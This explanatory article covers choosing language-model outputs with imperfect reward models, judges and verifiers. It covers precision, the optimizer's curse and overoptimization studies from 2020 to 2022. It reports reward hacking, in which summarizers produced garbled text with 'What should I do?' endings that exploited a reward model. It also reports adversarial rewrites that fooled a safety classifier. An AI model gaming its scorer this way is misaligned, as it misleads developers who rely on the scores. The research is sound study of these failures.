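# Selecting language-model outputs with an imperfect reward model or judge

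## Choosing outputs by a score instead of by true quality

Selecting language-model outputs by score means generating several answers to one request, rating each with an automatic scorer, and using only those that rate well. This works because language models produce text by random sampling, so answers to the same request differ and some are better than others. Developers use selection to get better results from a model without retraining it. However, selection takes more computing time, since the model writes many answers for each one that anybody reads, and it depends on the scorer, which makes mistakes in most fields.

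### The pipeline

A language model, the *generator*, produces the candidates. A scorer gives each candidate a *surrogate score*, a number or a pass/fail result that stands in for the quality people care about. A rule then uses the scores to choose among the candidates. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several systems that work this way. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a program-writing system, filters its code by running test cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 has a "high compute" mode that samples several answers and keeps the one with the best score. Many research groups also filter one model's outputs to make training data for another.

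The *gold label* is the judgement that the score stands in for. It might be a physician's verdict on a piece of medical advice, a mathematician's reading of a proof, or the result of running a complete test suite on a program. Gold labels are slow to obtain. An expert who needs ten minutes per answer would spend almost seventeen hours on 100 candidates for a single question. Machine checks can be slow too. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that write machine-learning programs, where running one candidate can take hours and the agent discards most of the programs it runs. A question that nobody has answered before also has no known answer to check candidates against.

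Several kinds of scorer are used in place of true quality. A *reward model* gives an output a numerical score after training on human preferences between answers, or on labels that mark answers as right or wrong. An *AI judge* is an ordinary language model instructed to grade outputs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, with a prompt that listed helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and requested a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible values. A *test suite* runs a generated program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Any of these is called a *verifier* when its job is to accept, reject or rank answers for correctness. All of them miss some errors. Dorner and colleagues mention insecure code that passes automated checks,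 and faulty reasoning that arrives at the right number.

Most people use the scores to select outputs in one of two ways. *Rejection sampling* draws outputs one at a time and stops at the first one whose score clears a set threshold. *Best-of-N* draws a fixed number N of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N uses a predictable amount of compute, and its N draws can run in parallel. The compute needed for rejection sampling varies with luck and the threshold, though it may stop after one draw on an easy question. When every candidate is wrong, best-of-N still returns the one with the highest score, and rejection sampling continues until a wrong answer clears the threshold.

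### Pass or fail

Suppose each output for a given question is either correct or wrong. The *base accuracy* p is the share of the generator's unfiltered outputs that are correct. The *true positive rate* T is the share of correct outputs that the filter accepts, and the *false positive rate* F is the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

Let p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, and let the generator write 1,000 outputs. Of these, 200 are correct, and the filter accepts 180 of them. The other 800 are wrong, and the filter accepts 80. That makes 260 accepted outputs, of which 180, or about 69%, are correct. In symbols:

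precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

*Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. The *false discovery rate* is the share that are wrong, here about 31%. The denominator of the formula is the share of all outputs that the filter accepts, so rejection sampling needs an average of 1/0.26 draws, just under four, for each output it returns. Dorner and colleagues derive both results and work out the extreme cases. A perfect filter has precision 1 and needs 1/p draws on average. A filter that accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate has precision p, the same as the generator with no filter.

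On a harder question, with p = 0.02, only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. The same filter accepts 18 of them, along with 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so precision falls to 18 out of 116, about 16%. The filter still classifies 90% of outputs correctly, as before, but wrong outputs now outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1, so most of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

The odds that an accepted output is correct equal the odds before filtering multiplied by T/F, the filter's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. Here T/F is 9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, or 69%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49, or 16%. Reaching 69% on the hard question would require a T/F of about 110. With T still at 0.9, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

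So a filter's precision depends on the outputs it receives, and a figure measured on one set of questions or one generator does not carry over to another. Precision also depends on how the pipeline handles rejected outputs. For example, a batch might have a base accuracy of 0.2 on half its questions and 0.02 on the other half. If the generator writes one output per question and the filter discards the failures, about 53% of the surviving outputs are correct. If rejection sampling continues until every question has an accepted output, the share drops to about 42%, the average of the two groups' precisions, because the hard questions are no longer dropped from the batch.

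These examples optimistically hold T and F fixed. Dorner and colleagues define both rates for a particular generator and a particular question, and a filter that catches one model's mistakes may miss another's. Both rates also depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold lowers F but usually lowers T too, and the ROC curve shows this tradeoff.

Even a filter with 69% precision can save a lot of money if a final check follows it. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) analyses pipelines that combine a cheap score with an expensive final check, such as running a program against hidden tests, and that stop only when an output passes that check. If it is known exactly how scores relate to correctness, the cheapest policy is to send an output to the final check when its chance of passing exceeds a single break-even level, and otherwise to discard it and draw again.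 In the example with p = 0.2, suppose that writing and scoring one output costs 1 unit and a final check costs 100. Checking every output then costs an average of 505 units per correct answer, while following the threshold rule by checking only the outputs that the filter accepts costs 150. Many pipelines have no final check, however, and an output accepted by this filter would go straight into use with a 31% chance of being wrong.

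### Graded quality

An essay, a summary or a research plan is seldom simply right or wrong. The usual simple model for such cases treats score and quality as two related bell curves. Take the candidates for one question, and put their surrogate scores and their gold quality each on a scale with mean zero and standard deviation one. Suppose that the two follow a joint (bivariate) normal distribution with correlation r. Then:

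gold quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

The noise is another standard normal variable, independent of the score, so selecting by score affects only the term that contains the score. The noise still averages zero among high-scoring outputs, so an output with score s has an expected gold quality of rs.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. With r = 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs therefore has an expected gold quality about 1.25 standard deviations above the generator's average. An output at that level is better than roughly 89% of unfiltered ones, but its quality is only half as far above average as its score. Among outputs with a score of 2.5, gold quality varies around 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so about 7% of them are worse than the generator's average output.

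Lee and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected gain over a random candidate is the correlation times the spread of gold quality times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. They identify this as the breeder's equation from quantitative genetics, which predicts how much a herd or crop improves when breeders let only the best reproduce.

Doubling the correlation r doubles the gain, but adding candidates helps much less, because the expected maximum grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, N. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Lee and colleagues restate the correlation as pairwise accuracy, the chance that a scorer puts two candidates in the right order. In this model, pairwise accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 67%. They calculate that a scorer with 61.5% pairwise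 accuracy needs 907 candidates to match what a scorer with 79.4% gets from eight.

Real outputs do not follow the model exactly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a normal curve and finds systematic departures, particularly in the tails. Departures there matter because best-of-N selects from the tail of the score distribution.

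*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a more general description that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It ranks outputs by score from 0 to 1 and writes Q(u) for the expected gold quality at rank u. Q is then the only property of the scorer that affects the value of best-of-N. In the normal model with a positive r, Q rises all the way up to rank 1, so more candidates always help. If Q falls near rank 1, a large enough N makes the selected outputs worse while their scores continue to rise, which is called *overoptimization*.

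It also matters that the correlation is measured among candidates for the same question. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, with four candidate answers per prompt. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers pooled together, but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variation in both scores and labels was between prompts, because all four answers were good on some prompts and poor on others. The scores and labels broadly matched on which prompts had good answers, which raises the pooled correlation but does not help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. A developer who put 0.47 into the model would expect nearly twice the gain that 0.27 implies.

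### The same problem with job applicants

Personnel psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. An employer can easily get an applicant's test score but can't see how they perform on the job until after hiring them, so the employer has to choose by the score. In 1939 H.C. Taylor and J.T. Russell published tables that give the share of the people hired who will be satisfactory, based on three numbers: the *validity* of the test, which is the correlation between test score and job performance; the *selection ratio*, which is the share of applicants hired; and the *base rate*, which is the share of applicants who would do the job satisfactorily.

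*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the guide to the statistics package personnelSelectionUtility, points out that this is the same as precision. The tables assume the bivariate normal model, with one cut-off on the test score and another on performance. In the guide's worked example, the base rate is 50%, the selection ratio 20% and the validity 0.35, and about 70% of those hired are satisfactory. Treated as a filter, the test has a T of about 0.28 and an F of about 0.12, and the precision formula gives the same 70%.

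Low base rates are as damaging here as they were for the filter. In the extract reprinted in O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables*, an employer who hires only the top 5% of scorers on a weak test, with a validity of 0.15, raises the share of satisfactory employees from a base rate of 5% to 9%. The same calculation works for a language model. If a scorer has r = 0.5 and the threshold accepts the top 1% of outputs, precision is about 71% when 20% of the unfiltered outputs are good enough, and about 21% when 2% are.

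The psychologists also had the graded version, in which rs is multiplied by the money value of one standard deviation of job performance. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*, a teaching text, gives an example where the test's validity (r) is 0.5, the people hired score on average one standard deviation above the mean (s = 1), and a standard deviation of job performance is worth £10,000 a year. The firm gains £5,000 per employee per year over hiring at random.

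### The optimizer's curse

An employer who uses these tables wants to know how good the selected people will be. Whether those people will be as good as their scores suggest is a separate question, and its best-known treatment comes from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high. Their "true values" correspond to gold labels and are also expensive to obtain. The estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting study, while finding the true values could cost millions.

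Their simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero, whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. These are the same expected maxima that appear in the breeder's equation. If the errors are positively correlated, the expected disappointment is smaller, because a shared error raises or lowers all the estimates together and has little effect on which option is chosen.

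*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's estimate exceeds A's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's true value. The difference for B averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so A's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

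A threshold produces the same effect with only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) considers a candidate whose true value is one standard deviation of measurement noise below the acceptance line. The measurement is unbiased, but when the candidate passes, its measured value is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high, because it passes only if the upward error exceeds one standard deviation.

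Hu and Tang also measured the curse in language models. They had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and in each generation a loop kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of test questions. Because this surrogate score is a small sample of the gold label, the two differ only by sampling noise, with no systematic difference. The final scores still exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Each loop used the same questions in every generation, so these gaps reflect repeated selection, whereas Smith and Winkler's theorem covers a single choice.

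### Surrogate gap and selection shortfall

The *surrogate gap* is the difference between the selected outputs' surrogate scores and their gold labels, measured on the same scale. It is a forecasting error and corresponds to Smith and Winkler's disappointment. The *selection shortfall* is the quality lost by selecting with the surrogate score instead of a perfect selector, given the same candidates.

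The gap and the shortfall can each occur without the other. With three options that are all worth zero, the gap is 0.85 but the shortfall is zero, because no other choice would have been better. If the true values are instead −1, 0 and 1, the gap falls to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which replaced incorrect simulation results in the original paper, including a figure of 0.22 for this case. But the shortfall grows, because the decision maker now picks a wrong option 27% of the time and loses at least one unit each time.

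The separation is exact in the bivariate normal model. For the best of 100 outputs at r = 0.5, the table expresses the same score in three ways, all in standard deviations of gold quality.

| How the score is expressed | Score of the selected output | Expected gold quality | Surrogate gap | Selection shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized to the same spread as gold quality | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
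| Gold quality plus independent noise | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 | 1.25 |
| Shrunk to the expected gold quality | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The middle row is Smith and Winkler's setting, in which the score is an unbiased but noisy estimate. A correlation of 0.5 then requires noise with three times the variance of gold quality, so both the top score and the disappointment are very large. The bottom row applies Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation and so shrinks extreme estimates towards the average. This removes the gap completely but doesn't change the shortfall, because all three versions of the score rank the 100 outputs identically and so select the same one. Shrinkage can change the choice if some candidates have noisier scores than others, because it then pulls their scores back by different amounts.

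Landesberg proves that a strictly increasing recalibration of a score doesn't change which output is selected, except when scores tie. In Landesberg's test of five AI judges, recalibration raised their pooled correlation with the labels by 23% on average but left the quality of their selections almost unchanged. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for leaderboards, where the candidates are whole models and the score is a benchmark result. Correcting the winner's score reduces the inflation, but models of nearly equal ability remain hard to rank. Gold labels on a sample of selected outputs can therefore correct the forecast of their quality, but reducing the shortfall requires a scorer that ranks outputs better.

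To measure the shortfall, Landesberg uses *recovery*, the judge's gain over random choice as a share of a perfect selector's gain. In the normal model, recovery equals the within-question correlation r. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 on the Chatbot Arena prompts, so the model predicts 27% recovery, but it recovered 21.0%. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Landesberg attributes the six-point gap in recovery mainly to ties. The judge used so few distinct scores that 67% of answer pairs tied, and a tie for the top score is broken at random. The formula has only one parameter but fits the five judges in the recalibration test well, predicting each judge's recovery to within about six points. These judges ranged from Llama-3.3-70B (a correlation of 0.23 and a recovery of 19%) to GPT-5.2 (0.70 and 69%).

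Both quantities can also be calculated when outputs are graded pass or fail. If a developer counts every accepted output as correct, the surrogate gap is the false discovery rate, which for the example filter is 31 percentage points on the question with p = 0.2 and 84 points on the question with p = 0.02. The shortfall depends on *coverage*, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. For independent draws, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.02, a pool of 100 candidates contains a correct answer 87% of the time, and a perfect selector would find it. Picking at random among the candidates the filter accepts returns a correct answer about 16% of the time, a shortfall of 71 points.

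## 2020 to 2022: the first reward models and verifiers used to select outputs

In the formulas above, a scorer's accuracy stays the same no matter how strict the selection is. Between 2020 and 2022, three teams tried strict selection with real scorers. Two of them, both at OpenAI, made selection stricter until output quality fell. The third, at Redwood Research, made a safety filter so strict that it rejected at least half of the outputs, and raters liked the remaining text almost as much as unfiltered text.

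### Summaries and a reward model

The usual automatic score for a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that the summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly, so in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model to score summaries instead. Their generator, a model similar to GPT-3, summarized posts from the discussion site Reddit in under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Paid labelers chose the better of two summaries of the same post, and the reward model learned to predict their choices from about 65,000 such comparisons. The difference d between two summaries' scores is the predicted log odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one, so the predicted chance is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

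Win rates put the surrogate and the gold label on one scale. Labelers compared each new summary with the one the post's author had written, and the gold label is how often the new summary won. The surrogate is the reward model's predicted win rate for the same comparisons, so the surrogate gap is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.

The team raised the scores with best-of-N, using up to 2,048 candidates, and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator itself to make high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty kept the trained generator close to the original, and a weaker penalty allowed stronger optimization. The team measured the distance between the two generators as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both give every summary the same probability. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.2 for eight candidates and 6.6 for 2,048.

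After moderate training, to a divergence of 18, the final 1.3-billion-parameter model produced summaries that labelers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

To find the limit of optimizing against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of generators against an earlier version of theirs, using different penalties. As the optimization grew stronger, the actual win rate first rose, then fell away from the predicted one. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences. The paper includes eight summaries from a generator at a divergence of 250. One, for a post about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight are in this style, but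 they still convey the rough gist of the posts, and all end by pleading for help or change.

The endings probably exploit a flaw that the team found in a separate test. They added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the posters were not asking for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the padded version higher about 66% of the time. Many posts in the training data do ask for advice, so a request for help usually indicates a faithful summary, and training turned that request into a fixed ending. The reward models also favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human evaluators preferred it about 76% of the time.

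Best-of-N was a milder test than reinforcement learning. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when the team selected summaries by ROUGE than when it used any of three reward models. At the same average reward, best-of-N and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved the generator farther from the original, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Even so, best-of-N could never have reached a divergence of 250, which by the formula would take about 10^109 candidates.

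The collapse was hard to predict from accuracy on ordinary outputs. On pairs of summaries from a generator that had not yet been trained against any reward model, the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeler 66% of the time, while two labelers agreed 69% of the time. In the bivariate normal model, 66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, but the bivariate normal model cannot produce a collapse at any positive correlation, because it assumes that the relationship found among typical outputs also holds at scores they never reach.

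### Math solutions and a verifier

Solutions to school math problems can be checked against an answer key, so nobody needs to compare them by hand. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Language models of the time did badly on them, often because one early mistake made the rest of the solution wrong. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on the problems solved 20.6% of the test set with one attempt per problem. Extrapolating from larger models, the team estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had.

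They trained a verifier instead. They first trained the generator for only two passes through the 7,500 training problems, because further passes raised its accuracy on a single attempt but made its solutions too alike, which reduced its coverage over 100 attempts. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the team labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier, a second model, on these roughly 750,000 solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the system used best-of-N with 100 new solutions per problem.

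With this procedure, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier helped only when there were enough training problems. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that with too few, it memorized the answers before it learned to recognize correct reasoning. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier may often use coarse heuristics to tell a particular generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking each solution thoroughly.

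Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then began to fall. Coverage cannot fall as candidates are added, so the decline must come entirely from a growing selection shortfall. The team suggested that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Work in 2025 derived more exactly how a score's errors can make accuracy fall. For most of their experiments, the team used 100 candidates, which gave most of the benefit with modest compute.

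Accuracy rose further when the system took several of the highest-scoring solutions and returned the answer that most of them reached. With 100 candidates, voting among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, the best number was about 30. Under best-of-N, one wrong solution with an unusually high score is enough to produce a wrong answer, but in a vote among 30 that answer loses unless many other high-scoring solutions share it.

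### Story continuations and a safety filter

The two OpenAI experiments used the score as a proxy for overall quality. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a score for one specific defect and measured quality separately. A generator took three sentences of fan fiction and produced a fourth. A much smaller classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced or worsened an injury to a person or animal. The system used rejection sampling, generating sentences until one scored below a threshold and stopping after 100 attempts if none did. The team chose injuries arbitrarily, as an example of a failure that ordinary people can recognize and a small model can learn to detect.

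Besides rejecting more harmless sentences, a stricter threshold may leave survivors that are duller or fit the story less well. To choose a threshold, the team needed to know how much quality each possible setting would cost. Asking people to judge fresh text at every setting would have been slow, so they built one set of human judgements that they could reuse:

1. For each prompt, the unfiltered generator wrote between 4 and 100 pairs of sentences. Prompts for which the classifier rejected more sentences got more pairs, to make it likely that at least one sentence would survive a very strict threshold of 0.0007.
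2. Contractors picked the better sentence in each pair. A tie counted as half a win for each.
3. For any threshold, the team kept only the sentences that scored below it and calculated the share of their contests that they had won. A prompt with no surviving sentence counted as zero.
4. They averaged the result over prompts.

Suppose a prompt has ten pairs of sentences. With no filter, all 20 sentences remain and have ten wins in total, so quality is 50%. If a threshold leaves 14 sentences with 6.5 wins in total, quality for that prompt is 46%. The contractors judge each pair once, and those judgements can be used to calculate quality at every threshold and for every version of the classifier.

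The rule was to take the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for quality stayed above 48%. This gave thresholds of about 0.002, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. Because the rule uses the lower end of the interval, the threshold depends on the number of judgements as well as on the filter. More judgements would narrow the interval and allow a lower threshold.

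The team then ran the finished system on 5,000 new prompts and compared its sentences with unfiltered ones. They also measured how many injuries got through, using 100,033 labelled sentences from the unfiltered generator, of which 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury. The table gives the results for four versions of the classifier. The team also trained the last three on text designed to fool the classifier.

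| Classifier | Threshold | Win rate against unfiltered text | Prompts with no accepted sentence | Harmless sentences rejected | Injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00174 | 49.3% ± 0.7 | 4 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With manual examples | 0.00208 | 49.6% ± 0.7 | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases as well | 0.00174 | 49.2% ± 0.7 | 9 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
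| With tool-assisted examples as well | 0.0018 | 49.4% ± 0.7 | 13 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The baseline filter cut the injury rate from 2.4% to 0.003%, about 800-fold, and lowered preference by less than one percentage point. If injury-free sentences count as correct in the pass-or-fail model, the filter had a true positive rate of 74.5% and accepted only 2 of the 2,447 injurious sentences. Its T/F was therefore roughly 900, compared with 9 for the example filter in the previous section. The generator's high base accuracy also helped. If half of its sentences had contained injuries, about 0.1% of the sentences accepted by a filter with the same two rates would have contained one.

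The overall win rates understate the filter's effect on the sentences it replaced. When the filtered and unfiltered sentences both scored below the threshold, the team recorded a tie without asking anyone, because both were then draws from the same distribution. About 70% of random sentences score below the threshold. For the baseline to average 49.3% overall, its replacements must have won just under 48% of the contests in which the filter would have rejected the unfiltered sentence, which is still a small loss.

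The filter also increased computing time. It rejected about 30% of random sentences but 50% to 60% of those the generator proposed during rejection sampling, because prompts that were already violent used up many draws. The system therefore needed an average of 2 to 2.5 draws per accepted sentence, instead of the 1.4 it would have needed at a uniform 30% rejection rate.

Those violent prompts also complicate the estimate of the failure rate. The test set had one sentence per prompt, so few of its accepted sentences came from the hardest prompts, whereas rejection sampling returns a sentence for almost every prompt. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight of 1/a, where a is the share of sentences that the classifier accepts for its prompt:

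failure rate = total weight of accepted sentences with an injury / total weight of all accepted sentences

They estimated *a* from 100 extra sentences per prompt. The correction was small for the baseline, whose unweighted rate is about 2.8 per 100,000, against 3.0 with the weights. It would matter much more for a filter whose mistakes were concentrated on the hardest prompts.

### What each team could check

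Stiennon and colleagues used trained labelers' judgments as the gold standard, with the researchers' own idea of a good summary as the underlying standard. On a sample of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On another set, using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Labelers' preferences also partly reflected a preference for longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered the trained models' win rates by about five points. The team could show that quality rises and then falls, but the labels were too noisy and expensive to trace the curve precisely or determine how its peak depends on the size of the reward model.

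The answer key in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment was far more consistent, and checking thousands of candidates against it took almost no effort. Contractors who solved a sample of the problems again disagreed about the answer on only 1.7% of them. But the key covers only the final number. A solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning counted as correct in both training and testing, so the reported accuracy does not measure how often this happened. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier sensibly gave a low score to a solution with bad reasoning and a correct answer, but this score was an error according to the answer key.

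Redwood's gold label was a human judgment of whether a sentence described an injury, made by two labelers and a third if they disagreed. Mistakes were so rare that the classifiers were hard to compare. After more than 100,000 labelled sentences, the best classifier had made two mistakes and the worst three, and the team warned that even their wide confidence intervals were probably too narrow. A few doubtful labels could also change such small counts. The four classifiers' mistakes involved only four different sentences, and the researchers considered just one of them clearly injurious. Another, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", could refer to an injury or a hangover. The failure rate also applies only to sentences that this generator tends to write. A researcher who rewrote text to fool the classifier got it to accept a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

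The team measured quality only one sentence at a time and did not test whether the small losses add up over a longer story. They also pointed out that avoiding injuries rarely conflicts with writing a good next sentence. A filter for factual errors in medical advice, by contrast, might reject the most specific and useful answers first.

None of the teams concluded that selection was close to its limit. Stiennon and colleagues regarded overoptimization as a fault of imperfect reward models, and found that doubling the training data or the model size made a reward model about one or two percentage points more accurate. Cobbe and colleagues expected verifiers to work well on harder problems. Ziegler and colleagues thought it plausible that, for most open-ended writing tasks, a filter could reject half of the candidates without seriously reducing quality, as long as safety and quality did not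 strongly conflict, though they expected some important tasks to be harder. Later researchers replaced the human raters with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the true quality. This gave them enough labels to fit a curve to the rise and fall of quality, and they showed that the point at which more selection stops helping depends on where the score used for selection is wrong.

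## 2022 to 2024: measuring the gap with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the use of a large reward model in place of human raters. Later teams used the same design to test remedies for overoptimization, but it cannot detect errors that the large reward model shares with the smaller ones being tested.

### The design

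All the models in the experiment came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters and answered written instructions of many kinds. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. The *proxies*, the reward models that did the selecting, had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

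1. The generator wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them. The team marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, without adding any random mistakes, and collected 100,000 such comparisons.
2. Each proxy learned to predict these preferences from up to 90,000 of the comparisons. The team kept the other 10,000 for testing.
3. The generator wrote many new answers per prompt, and best-of-N picked the one with the highest proxy score. N went up to 60,000.
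4. The gold model scored the answers that the proxy had picked.

The team shifted the scores so that the unfiltered generator averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. They used one pool of answers to measure results for every N up to the size of the pool. After sorting the pool by proxy score, they calculated the exact chance that each answer would rank first in a random subset of N answers, and weighted its gold score by that chance.

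In one example from the paper, a 12-million-parameter proxy chooses among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, it picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100, it picked a description of a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Because results for a single question are this erratic, the paper averages over many questions.

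### KL divergence

The horizontal axis of the team's curves is the KL divergence, which Stiennon and colleagues used to measure how far optimization had moved the generator. For each output that selection returns, we can divide its probability after selection by its probability before. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the returned outputs. If selection makes every output it returns ten times as likely, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

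For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N. Rank all possible outputs by score from 0 to 1. An output at rank u wins if the other N − 1 candidates all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the output's probability by N × u^(N−1), and the logarithm of this is log N + (N − 1) log u. For the winning output, log u averages −1/N, which gives the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used:

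KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

Each tenfold increase in N eventually adds about 2.3 to the formula's value. The derivation assumes that no two candidates are identical. If a generator always wrote the same answer, best-of-N would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound.

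### The fitted law

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R of the selected answers follows

R(d) = d(a − bd)

The coefficient a is the curve's initial slope, where selection is weak, and b determines how quickly the curve bends down. The team chose this form by trial and error, using results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 candidates, and the formula predicted the new results well.

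The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). With the invented coefficients a = 0.8 and b = 0.16, the peak is at d = 0.8/0.32 = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. Setting log N − (N − 1)/N equal to 6.25 gives log N ≈ 7.25, so N is about 1,400.

| Candidates (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold score with the invented coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
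| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is very flat around its peak at 1,400 candidates, so 100 candidates already give 94% of the maximum gain. The position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If b were a quarter smaller, at 0.12, the peak would move to about 180,000 candidates. But a developer who overestimated b by this much and stopped at 1,400 would lose little, with a gold score of 1.25 instead of 1.33.

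The proxy score keeps rising after gold quality peaks, so the surrogate gap keeps widening. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

They explained the two coefficients differently. Normally distributed noise in the proxy's scores, as in the bivariate normal model, can lower a but cannot make the curve turn down. They expected b to come mainly from answers unlike those the proxy had trained on, but did not test this. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

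Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different law, d(a − b log d). As in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, it needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and the two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Here, though, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Larger proxies and more data

With 90,000 comparisons, both coefficients for best-of-N changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a lower coefficient b and gave better gold scores overall. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

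More comparisons also raised gold scores and made them decline less, but the coefficients did not follow a clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

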